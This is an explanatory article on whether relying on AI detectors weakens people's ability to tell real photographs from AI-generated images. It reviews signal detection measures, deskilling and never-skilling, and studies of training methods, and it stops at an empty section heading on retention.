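# Does relying on AI to verify images erode people's skill at judging authenticity?

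## The task of judging an image, and what losing the skill would mean

An AI-generated image is a picture made entirely by a generative model (a generator), usually from a written description. Familiar generators include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tool inside ChatGPT. They can produce portraits and news-like scenes that many viewers take for photographs. The word "deepfake" covers these pictures as well as altered pictures and videos of real people. A detector is software that labels an image as real or AI-generated. Some detectors are specialised programs, but many people use a chatbot. In the first days after Israel's airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, hundreds of users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether an AI-generated video of a bombed-out airport was real, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025).

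People who hand the judgement over in this way may get worse at making it themselves. That would matter because detectors make mistakes, and to catch one, a person must be able to see that something is off. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, which describes a test of seven chatbots on ten press photographs, concluded that such tools often fail during protests, conflicts and natural disasters, when people most need them. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT had all labelled as real an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission. People can check a picture in other ways, such as tracing who posted it first, but something has to prompt them to start.

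After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, a social media account posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*).

### Telling images apart and being suspicious

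In most experiments, the viewer sees one image at a time and answers "real" or "AI-generated". The share of correct answers is called unaided accuracy when no detector is present and aided accuracy when the screen shows a detector's verdict.

Accuracy depends on both a viewer's ability to tell real images from fake ones and their tendency to suspect fakes. A viewer who calls every picture fake will catch every fake and score 50% on a set that is half real, without being able to tell the images apart. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates ability from suspicion by measuring two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated images that the viewer calls AI-generated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real photographs that the viewer calls AI-generated.

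The theory assumes that every image leaves the viewer with some amount of evidence of fakery. AI-generated images leave more on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the amounts form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer sets a threshold somewhere on this scale and answers "AI" for anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Kamali and colleagues, who applied the method to real and AI-generated images, give the formulas:

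d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1, and Z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. The sign of c shows which answer the viewer leans towards, with negative values for "AI" and positive values for "real".

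A viewer with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.05, since Z(0.70) is 0.52 and Z(0.30) is −0.52. If this viewer then reads alarming articles about deepfakes and grows more suspicious, hits might rise to 80% and false alarms to 42%. The Z values would then be 0.84 and −0.20, giving a d′ of about 1.04. A test containing only fakes would show a ten-point improvement, even though the viewer's ability to tell fake images from real ones had barely changed.

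| | Before | After growing suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70% | 80% |
| False alarms | 30% | 42% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy if half the images are fake | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy if one image in ten is fake | 70% | 60% |

The last row is there because researchers choose the mix of real and fake images in an experiment. When most of the images are real photographs, extra suspicion lowers accuracy far more than it would in a test with equal numbers of each.

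Bias can offset the benefit of high sensitivity. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 AI models on 198 portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 labelled all 132 AI-generated portraits correctly, and its sensitivity (d′) was 3.4, well above the 2.3 or 2.4 of adults in their twenties. But it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. With real and fake images weighted equally, its accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.5% of the young adults, who showed little bias (c close to zero).

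A loss of skill would therefore show up as a drop in d′. A person who has spent a year using a detector that over-reports fakes might become more inclined to call images fake without getting any worse at telling real images from fake ones.

### How well people do without training

Accuracy in studies published in 2025 and 2026 ranges from near chance to about 85%. In an online test reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users judged pictures of men and women in rounds of 20 and got 54% right. They recognised 52% of the AI-generated images and 56% of the real photographs, a d′ of about 0.2. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a mean accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 adults tested on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

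Both tests used the same question and the same sort of subject, and much of the gap in their results probably comes from the choice of images. Pavão fed the captions of real photographs to Midjourney several times each and picked the most convincing results by hand. Pavão acknowledges that this biases the set towards hard cases, but argues that people who post fakes also pick their best ones. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, tried instead to show typical AI output, including some images with obvious errors. Some 12,500 players of their online quiz made about 287,000 judgements in August 2024 and were right 62% of the time.

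People's accuracy also depends on which generator made the image, and images from newer generators are not always harder to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 524 people the same test with faces from one of five generators. Before any training, people who judged single images got about 57% right with StyleGAN2 (2020), 65% with StyleGAN3, 70% to 73% with GRAM-HD (2023), 75% to 82% with GPT-5's image tool, and 88% to 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues think even untrained people notice the over-polished, idealised look of faces from the two newest generators, while the errors in StyleGAN faces are harder to see because they are in skin texture and other small details.

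Roca and colleagues similarly found that their players correctly judged fewer than half of the older faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of model that includes StyleGAN. The researchers suggest that these generators produce pictures that look like amateur snapshots because they learned from them. They also show that a newer generator will imitate that style if the prompt asks for it. If that is right, part of people's current skill is noticing a glossy look, and a forger can avoid that look by rewording a prompt.

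Accuracy also depends on what the images show. Players of the Microsoft quiz did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. The choice of real photographs affects accuracy too. Of more than 1,000 images in the quiz, only three fooled over 80% of the people who saw them, and all three were genuine. Players judged the hardest one correctly 12.6% of the time. It shows American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of the camera's fast shutter.

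Accuracy also varies with who is looking. Kim and colleagues, reusing the data behind the 85% result, put accuracy at about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties. The decline with age was steeper on phones than on computers. Profession seems to help less than one might hope. The 32 United States intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested scored 72% before training, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger set that supplied most of the analysts' images. In that public experiment, which had more than 50,000 participants, some people caught only 32% of the AI-generated images and others caught all of them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*.

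It is hard to say how far these results apply to a person scrolling through a feed. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their quick answers were close to random. Kim and colleagues call their own task narrow and clean, since each trial showed a single portrait from a curated pool with equal numbers of real and fake images. They also raise the possibility that people are learning from daily exposure, which their data cannot test. Comparing these results with older work is even harder. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies up to December 2023, most of them on video, and found that they measured performance in too many different ways to compare their results. There is no single baseline for human skill, so a decline can only be measured for a given kind of viewer and a given kind of image.

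### Automation bias, deskilling and never-skilling

Three different things can go wrong when a person works with a detector, and writers on the subject often confuse them. Suppose a picture editor's detector labels an AI-generated photograph of a flooded street as real. On her own, she would have noticed the distorted lettering on a shop sign, but after seeing the label she looks less closely and agrees with it. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Her skill may be unchanged, and she may catch a similar picture the next day with the detector switched off.

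Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a machine takes over the task. It would show if the editor used the detector for a year, then worked without it and missed the kinds of fakes she used to catch. Never-skilling is the failure to learn the skill because the machine was there from the start. A junior colleague who has had the detector since the first day may never learn to check the lettering in an image.

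The discussion of these risks is most developed in medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the concepts of deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together. Mis-skilling means learning a distorted way of judging from the machine's errors. For example, a viewer might learn from a faulty detector that frozen rotor blades are a sign of fakery. *AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with the years of training and deskilling with experienced clinicians.

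That division by career stage does not apply well to images, because most people never train in judging them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a more relevant point, that a clinician with long general experience can still be a beginner with a particular presentation of a disease. Similarly, someone who has learned to spot the fused hair and odd earrings in an older generator's images may be a beginner again when a new generator appears.

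*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats automation bias as the cause of deskilling. In its account, each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but together they erode the delegated skill. This mechanism is plausible, but it cannot be the only one, because people using a detector that was always right would never make an error of automation bias and would still stop practising. The paper also holds that deskilling is the easiest of these failures to see, since earlier assessments show that the person was once competent. This may be true of doctors, but hardly anyone has a record of how well they used to judge images.

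Pavão's users were 54% accurate, four points above guessing, so losing all their skill with those images would lower their accuracy by only four points. For such people, never-skilling is the larger risk, because they mostly stand to lose improvement that has not happened yet. Some of that improvement could come from training, which raises accuracy in several studies, and some may come from ordinary exposure. Roca and colleagues suspect that the public has already grown used to the look of the best-known generators. Kim and Kim found that phone users who reported more contact with AI were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), though people who seek out AI may differ in other ways too. If people learn by looking hard at pictures and sometimes finding out the truth, a detector that gives the answer first could interrupt that learning.

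Young adults judging ChatGPT-4o portraits, by contrast, are nearly 90% accurate, so they have considerable skill to lose, and deskilling in the strict sense is possible for them. A study that looked for deskilling with images as hard as Pavão's could hardly find any, because people's accuracy would start too low to fall much further.

### The skilling effect

To say that a detector has damaged a person's skill is to say that the person would have judged better had they never used it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, turn this into a definition. The skilling effect is how well people do without help at a given moment, after having had help with every earlier decision, minus how well the same people would have done at that moment with no help at any point. In slightly simplified symbols:

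λₜ = (1/N) × Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0) − Yᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)]

Here N is the number of people, and Yᵢₜ is person i's result on decision t, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The string in brackets is the person's history, with a 1 for each image judged with the detector and a 0 for each judged without it. Both strings end in 0 because both describe an unaided judgement at time t. Summing over all N people and dividing by N gives the average difference. Wang and Baiocchi call a negative λ deskilling. They call a positive λ upskilling, meaning that people gained something from the detector that lasted after it was removed.

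The definition distinguishes this kind of harm from automation bias. Wang and Baiocchi give a mathematical model in which users increasingly agree with an algorithm as they get used to it, whether it is right or wrong. The skilling effect is still zero, because without the algorithm these users decide as well as they would have if they had never used it. The framework assumes an algorithm that gives one recommendation and does not change during the study. That describes a dedicated detector better than a chatbot that its maker keeps updating, though Wang and Baiocchi think the same concepts apply to generative models.

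Nobody can both use a detector and go without it over the same period, so the score that users would have had without it has to be estimated from other people, ideally a randomly chosen group that works without the detector throughout. Comparing people with their own earlier scores instead can give quite a different answer. Suppose a news agency tests its staff without a detector in January and finds 70% accuracy. It gives a random half of them a detector for six months, and in July it tests everyone again, without the detector, on images then in circulation. The table shows two invented outcomes.

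| | January, everyone | July, detector users | July, never assisted | Change in detector users | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images have become harder | 70% | 64% | 64% | −6 points | 0 |
| Staff learn from practice | 70% | 73% | 79% | +3 points | −6 points |

In the first case, the images caused the six-point fall, since accuracy fell just as far among staff who never used the detector. A before-and-after comparison of the detector's users alone would make the detector look responsible. In the second case, the detector reduced its users' improvement by six points, since they improved by three points while their unassisted colleagues improved by nine. The same comparison would hide this loss because it would show only that the users improved. Judging by the five generators that Guo and colleagues compared, a change in the images people see could alone raise or lower accuracy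 by far more than six points.

In the second case, Wang and Baiocchi would read the −6 as a sign of deskilling, although nobody in that office lost any skill they had in January. By the medical definitions, it is closer to never-skilling, or to what *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls "upskilling inhibition", a reduction in the opportunities to acquire a skill. To tell deskilling from these, a researcher needs a starting score, a comparison group, and images of equal difficulty at both tests. Such care is uncommon. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed took any account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

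The choice of Y can also mislead. If Y is whether the answer was correct, a change in suspicion can look like a change in skill. Suppose that after months with a detector, a viewer went from 70% hits and 30% false alarms to 80% and 42%, while never-assisted viewers stayed the same. The skilling effect would be about −10 points on a test with one fake in ten and +10 on a test with only fakes, although sensitivity had barely changed. Readers can distinguish a change in suspicion from a change in skill if a study reports hits and false alarms separately.

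## How people can be trained to spot AI-generated images

A short lesson usually helps people spot AI-generated images. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, training that took between five minutes and an hour raised the share of AI-generated images that people caught, by 8 to 23 percentage points in the more successful cases. Accuracy on real photographs rose much less, and in several experiments it fell. Training can make people better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, more inclined to suspect that any image is fake, or both, and the size of each effect varied between studies.

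### How practice changes what people see

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in seeing differences, gained through practice with many examples. It is how a radiologist learns to see a hairline fracture in an X-ray that looks uniformly grey to a first-year student. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) use a textbook definition of the resulting skill, an "enhanced ability to discriminate between and to classify stimuli". The psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who did much to found the field, saw this learning as a change in attention. In her view, a beginner takes in many features of an image, most of them useless for the decision, and practice narrows attention to the few that differ between the categories.

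A simple model treats the viewer's judgement as a weighted sum. Suppose a viewer looks at k features of a face, such as the symmetry of the eyes or the texture of the skin, and xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The evidence that the face is AI-generated is then

E = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The weight wᵢ expresses how much the viewer lets feature i count, and in which direction. If the features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the viewer's sensitivity is

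d′ = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₖδₖ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

where δᵢ is the average difference in feature i between AI-generated and real faces. A feature that does not differ between the two has a δ of zero. Paying attention to it adds to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, so it lowers sensitivity. Sensitivity is highest when every weight is proportional to its δ, and learning consists of moving the weights in that direction.

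People learn to spot AI-generated images through feedback. A viewer who guesses and immediately finds out the guess was wrong can still look at the picture and work out what was misleading. Learners also need to see a variety of fakes, because those who see only a few may latch on to something the fakes happen to share, such as a blurred background. The order of the images matters too. A training project at the University of Southampton mixes real and AI-generated images instead of showing them in separate batches, citing a 2008 study by Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork. The study found that people learned to recognise painters' styles better when paintings by different artists alternated, presumably because it is easier to compare examples that appear close together. The Southampton trainees guess before they receive the correct answer, and each block of practice concentrates on one feature,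 which may or may not be useful for spotting fakes.

Medical students can already practise this way. Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues have built perceptual learning modules. The student classifies images in quick succession, such as skin lesions or diseased tissue under a microscope, and sees the right answer after each. The program brings back categories the student gets wrong or answers slowly, and drops those the student has mastered. It keeps presenting new examples, so memorising individual pictures does not help. Students who used these modules became faster and more accurate on images they had not seen before.

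People scrolling through a feed seldom find out whether a picture they glanced at was real, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Medical students learning to recognize melanoma can check their judgments against biopsy results. Formal training can give people similar feedback by telling them which images were real, but it can't solve the problem that image generators change every few months, while melanomas look much as they did ten years ago.

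### Why lists of errors did little at first

Early attempts to train people on AI faces had modest results. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested people on 128 faces each, half real, drawn from a pool of 400 photographs and 400 StyleGAN2 faces. According to Rehman et al. (2025), untrained people scored close to 50%, and people who had first seen a short tutorial on artifacts scored 59%. Chen and colleagues point out that the trained group's accuracy did not improve over the session, even though people in it learned after each answer whether they were right.

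A year later Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg tested three kinds of help. One group saw labelled examples of synthetic faces, another read advice on the errors to look for, and a third read the advice and got reminders during the test. Each group scored about 60%, against 51% for people with no help, but the differences were not statistically significant (recounted in Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*). The nine-point gap may well be real but too small for that study to confirm, and even then it would be a modest improvement.

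A bare list probably does so little partly because readers cannot tell from words such as "odd skin texture" what the oddity looks like or how much of it is too much, and real photographs also have blurred edges and strange shadows. In other cases, the listed errors may be missing from the AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues describe Nightingale and Farid's StyleGAN2 faces as free of obvious artifacts, so a person who searches those faces for mismatched earrings is giving weight to a feature whose δ is close to zero.

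*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,112 Americans that separated the effect of written hints from the effect of pictures. One group read five hints, one per page, about anatomical errors, a look that is too perfect, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and scenes that make no social or historical sense. Another group read the same hints, each with an AI-generated picture and a sentence pointing to the mistake. In one picture, an unsupported saucer floated beneath a cup. In another, a man brushing his teeth was reflected using the wrong arm.

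Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake, including pictures from Midjourney and DALL-E 3 and fakes that had gone viral. People with no training caught 61.3% of the fakes, those who read the list caught 68.8%, and those who also saw the examples caught 74.3%. The list alone did help here, probably because these images contained more of the errors it described than StyleGAN2 portraits do. Adding the examples improved detection by a similar amount.

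Three other lessons in the same experiment produced no significant improvement. People who read how image generators work caught 64.5% of the fakes. People who judged ten practice images, with feedback after each but no explanation, caught 60.0%, slightly fewer than the untrained group. This is only weak evidence against the theory of perceptual learning, because ten images is very little practice. It is harder to explain why people who played a game caught only 65.7%, since they saw the same pictures and hints as the most successful group. Players had 30 seconds to click on each error, and perhaps the time limit and the points distracted them from the hints, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

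### What artifact training teaches

Chen and colleagues had 237 American adults judge 32 faces in each of three rounds, with a lesson before each of the last two. In each round, half the faces were photographs, a quarter came from StyleGAN2 and a quarter from StyleGAN3. One group studied enlarged examples of three artifacts, in accessories, skin and backgrounds. Another looked at sets of real faces, each set followed by a synthetic face of the same race and gender, with no errors pointed out. A third group did both. As perceptual learning predicts, 54% of the people who had only looked at the sets of faces later named at least one of the three artifacts without having been taught it.

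Gray and colleagues gave typical viewers and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, a lesson of about five minutes on spotting AI-generated faces. It showed six faces made by StyleGAN3 and pointed out the flaw in each, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. Participants then practised on ten faces with feedback and saw the six examples again. The test showed 80 photographs and 80 StyleGAN3 faces, one at a time. Separate groups took it with and without the lesson. There were 76 trained and 63 untrained super-recognisers, and 70 trained and 61 untrained typical viewers recruited online.

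Kamali and colleagues gave the most thorough lesson, to 32 intelligence analysts. An expert spent half an hour taking them through 50 AI-generated and seven real images, organised under much the same five kinds of error that Geissler and colleagues used. The real images had flaws from compression and focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw alone does not prove an image is fake. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it, with unlimited time and the option to zoom in. These images were portraits, full-length shots, and posed and candid groups.

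The table gives accuracy without training and after the first lesson. Figures marked with an asterisk are approximate because they are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Study | AI-generated images caught | Real photographs recognised | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, all three groups | 52% → 71% | 64% → 59% | 0.41 → 0.79* |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 63% → 64%* | 0.02 → 0.74 |
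| Gray and colleagues, typical viewers | 31% → 51% | 54% → 49%* | −0.49 → −0.07 |
| Geissler and colleagues, hints with pictures | 61% → 74% | 84% → 80% | 1.28 → 1.49* |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | 78% → 86%* | 64% → 67%* | up by 0.36 |

The paper's abstract reports that the analysts improved by 9 points overall, from a baseline of 72%, and by 14.2 points on real images. Both gains are larger than the ones given here. The researchers split the images into two sets. Half the analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse.

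| | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who began with set A | 72% (set A) | 73% (set B) | +1 |
| Analysts who began with set B | 68% (set B) | 78% (set A) | +10 |

Set A was evidently easier, so switching to it raised analysts' scores and switching away from it lowered them by the same amount, apart from any effect of the lesson. Averaging the two groups' changes, 10 points and 1 point, cancels this out and gives a gain of about 5.5 points. The 9 points in the abstract are the difference between those changes, which reflects how unequal the sets were. The same correction reduces the gain on real images from 14.2 points to about 3 and puts the gain on AI-generated images at about 8. The paper's results by professional experience fit the smaller estimate. Analysts with no background in digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year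 gained 5.4, and those with more gained 2.0. Each group made up about a third of the sample, so the average is again about 5.5.

The paper's estimates for different kinds of picture, including a gain of nearly 40 points on portraits, come from the same calculation as the 9-point estimate. They may mostly reflect which pictures were in which set.

The effect remains in an analysis that avoids this problem by averaging over the two orders, where the analysts' d′ rose by a statistically significant 0.36. Their written reasons also changed. Before the lesson they tended to give reasons such as "fingers" or "something looks off", while afterwards one analyst noted that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could come from having just judged 40 images. That seems unlikely to explain much of it, since Geissler and colleagues found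 no sign that untrained people got better at their test after taking it once.

### Better eyes or more suspicion

Sensitivity rose in every row of the table, so none of these lessons only made people more suspicious. The clearest evidence comes from a second test by Gray and colleagues, in which new participants saw a real and an AI-generated face side by side and had to pick the fake. Being more suspicious in general doesn't help on this test, because every pair contains exactly one fake. Trained super-recognisers got 64% of the pairs right, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Typical viewers got 48% right with training and 42% without.

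Even after training, typical viewers did no better than chance. Before training they did worse than chance because AI faces seemed more real to them than real ones, and the lesson did little more than correct this. Trained people also took nearly twice as long to judge each single face (for typical viewers, about 3.0 seconds instead of 1.6), so some of the improvement might come from taking more care. But untrained people who took longer on single faces were not significantly more accurate, so extra time probably was not enough without some idea of what to look for.

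After one lesson, Chen's participants were better at spotting StyleGAN2 faces but also more likely to call real photographs synthetic. In the first round, they called about 36% of both the StyleGAN2 faces and the real photographs synthetic, so they could not tell the two apart. After the lesson, the figures were about 59% and 41%, which shows a modest ability to distinguish them.

A second lesson further reduced accuracy on real faces among people who studied only artifacts, from 59% after the first lesson to 54%. Accuracy barely changed in the other two groups. Among people who had done well in the first round, the artifact group fell from 76% to 54% on real faces over the whole experiment. Part of that drop is expected because some high first scores were due to luck, but strong starters in the other groups dropped by only six to nine points. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference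 to the artifact lesson's material, which contained only synthetic faces and none labelled as real.

The lesson with pictures in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues had the same gap. Roughly nine points of its 13-point gain in fakes caught came from a greater readiness to answer "fake", and the rest came from better discrimination. If the group had moved its threshold as far as it did but had become no better at telling the images apart, it would have caught about 71% of the fakes and recognised 77% of the photographs, according to the formulas for d′ and c. It actually caught 74% of the fakes and recognised 80% of the photographs.

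Geissler and colleagues' test does not establish their claim that the lessons made nobody more sceptical of real images. They checked whether accuracy on photographs had stayed within five points of the untrained group's, and for this lesson the result was inconclusive, with a plausible range from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. The high share of fakes, two thirds of the images, also favoured the lesson. If one image in ten were fake, which might be closer to what many people see, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give the trained group an overall accuracy of about 79%, below the untrained group's 82%.

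The analysts, whose lesson included imperfect real photographs, became slightly better at recognizing real images, and the shift in their response bias was small and not significant. Seven slides may not account for these results, because the analysts were also professionals who had time to look. Still, the studies together suggest that people who learn only what fakes look like start finding those signs in real photographs, and that including labelled real photographs in the training limits this tendency.

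### Teaching overall impressions

Typical viewers in Gray's study scored below chance, with a d′ of −0.49, which suggests another kind of training. A d′ below zero means that people detect a difference between AI faces and real ones but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller et al., 2023) reports that White faces made by StyleGAN2, which was trained mostly on White faces, passed as human more often than photographs of actual White people did. This did not happen with faces of other races. When people rated the faces on qualities such as proportion and familiarity, a statistical classifier could use those ratings to sort real from AI-generated faces with 94% accuracy, according to PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023). People's impressions contained useful information, but they misinterpreted it. For example, they took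 well-proportioned faces for human, when such faces were more likely to be AI-generated.

Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that image generators learn the patterns common to millions of faces and compose new faces from them, so the results come out close to average. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable.

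In the weighted-sum model, a viewer can get much better at spotting AI faces by reinterpreting features they already see. In an invented example, AI faces are more symmetrical than real ones by 0.6 standard deviations and blanker in expression by 0.4. A viewer who counts a blank expression as a sign of AI but symmetry as a sign of a real person has weights of +1 and −1, which gives a d′ of (0.4 − 0.6)/√2, or −0.14. If the viewer learns to count symmetry as a sign of AI too, d′ rises to (0.4 + 0.6)/√2, or 0.71, even though they perceive both features no more sharply than before.

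*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson in which trainees see a face labelled as human or AI-generated, then rate it for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The session takes about 30 minutes, according to The Martlet, the student newspaper of the University of Victoria in Canada. Nobody tells the trainees how to use the six qualities, so they have to notice for themselves that the faces they keep rating as symmetrical are the ones labelled AI-generated.

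All 45 people in the main study improved on faces that had not appeared in the training, and the best became nearly perfect. In a separate study, people took the tests without the training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. A team at the University of Victoria then repeated the training online with new participants and saw improvement of the same size. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, the university's own account by MacLaurin, reports that those participants also became faster, whereas the trained people in Gray's experiments had slowed down. The difference makes sense if people looking for artifacts have to search the picture, while people using an overall impression can judge it at a glance.

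News coverage reported that accuracy "nearly doubled". The abstract gives no starting point for this mean accuracy, but it must have been around 50% or lower to nearly double. MacLaurin reports that accuracy at detecting AI faces rose by nearly 30 per cent. If that means percentage points, both descriptions fit a rise from the low or middle 30s to the 60s. That starting point would be close to the 31% of StyleGAN3 faces that Gray's untrained viewers caught. So accuracy on these faces, which fool most people, probably rose from well below 50% to somewhat above it.

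Neither figure measures accuracy on real faces, but other results suggest that these trainees did learn to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Simply answering "AI" more often could not have made anyone nearly perfect at separating the two. The participants' confidence also matched their performance after the training, but not before it. The Southampton group, whose training also draws on Miller et al., found that people moved from below-chance to above-chance discrimination in experiments with 661 participants (*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*).

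### Artifacts or impressions

Dawel and colleagues call training on artifacts "largely ineffective". Their main objection is that artifacts disappear. Dawel said in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that generators are getting too good and that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws anyway. Results from untrained people support her. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognise about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Lessons about artifacts such as extra fingers become less useful once generators stop producing them, but a drift towards the average results from how the generator learns, so an update may not remove it.

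People who are naturally good at spotting AI-generated faces also seem to rely on something other than artifacts. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15%, and linked this advantage to the averageness of AI faces. Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognisers already owed their advantage to spotting artifacts, a lesson on artifacts should help them less than others, but it helped them just as much. General skill at recognising objects also predicts success with AI faces. In *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces*, Chow and McGugin suggest this reflects robust visual processing under difficult conditions more than a talent for finding flaws.

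Still, "largely ineffective" is too harsh, because training raised d′ by 0.36 for the analysts and by about 0.7 for the super-recognisers. That verdict does fit the early studies and the typical viewers in Gray's experiments, who reached only chance. It also comes mainly from research on StyleGAN portraits, where artifacts are scarcest and overall impressions most useful. Judging a face's symmetry and expressiveness would not have helped anyone assess the picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster. Viewers needed to notice something wrong with the masonry or the water, or to doubt that a minor earthquake could do such damage. The artifact lessons do teach people to look for such problems.

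The two methods overlap more than the dispute suggests, because the lists Kamali and Geissler used include waxy skin and a cinematic, over-perfect look. These features are as much impressions of the whole picture as errors in it.

Overall impressions of AI faces may also differ from one image generator to another. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, which used faces from a tool other than StyleGAN2, also found that AI faces were more attractive than real ones. But its participants remembered the AI faces better than the human ones, the opposite of what Dawel's trainees would have learned about memorability. Without any training, they correctly told AI faces from real ones about 65% of the time.

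Dawel's team acknowledges that it has so far shown its method to work only on StyleGAN faces. None of these studies compared both kinds of lesson using similar people and the same images. The case for teaching people to use impressions rather than artifacts therefore rests on comparing separate experiments, in which untrained participants caught from 31% to 78% of the AI-generated images.

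## How long the training lasts and whether it works on new image generators

People who have learned to spot AI-generated images can get worse at it because they forget what they learned or because new generators no longer make the errors they learned to look for. The evidence on forgetting is limited but encouraging, since one short lesson still seemed to help people five months later. There is less evidence on new generators, and some of it suggests that a lesson poorly matched to the generator can be worse than no lesson.

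### Five months after one lesson

Most training experiments test people right after the lesson, but Guo and colleagues tested their participants again five months later. They randomly assigned 524 adults to one of five generators and one of two lessons. The general lesson, a five-minute video with ten practice questions, covered errors from all five generators. The specific lesson, a one- to three-minute video with five practice questions, covered only errors from the generator whose images the person was judging. Both lessons explained the answer to every practice question.

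Before and after the lesson, people judged ten single images and ten pairs of one real photograph and one AI-generated face. The table shows their accuracy on the single images.

| Generator | General lesson | Specific lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
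| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

For the three older generators, the difference in gains between the lessons was not statistically significant. For GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the gains from the specific lesson were larger by 11 and 15 points, respectively. The general lesson made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion images. They were already catching more than 90% of the fakes before the lesson, and afterward they mistook more real photographs for fakes.

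Five months later, 342 participants returned. Without seeing the lesson again, they retook the test they had taken just after it, with the same images. They then judged 20 new images, whose fakes came from the same generator as before. Guo and colleagues compared the old and new scores in 20 conditions (five generators, two lessons, and single images or pairs). The average change ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4, and none of the falls was statistically significant. Accuracy on the new images followed a similar pattern. About 62% of people remembered at least some of the lesson, and roughly three quarters said they still looked for unnatural skin and an over-perfect style.

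### How much forgetting the retest could have missed

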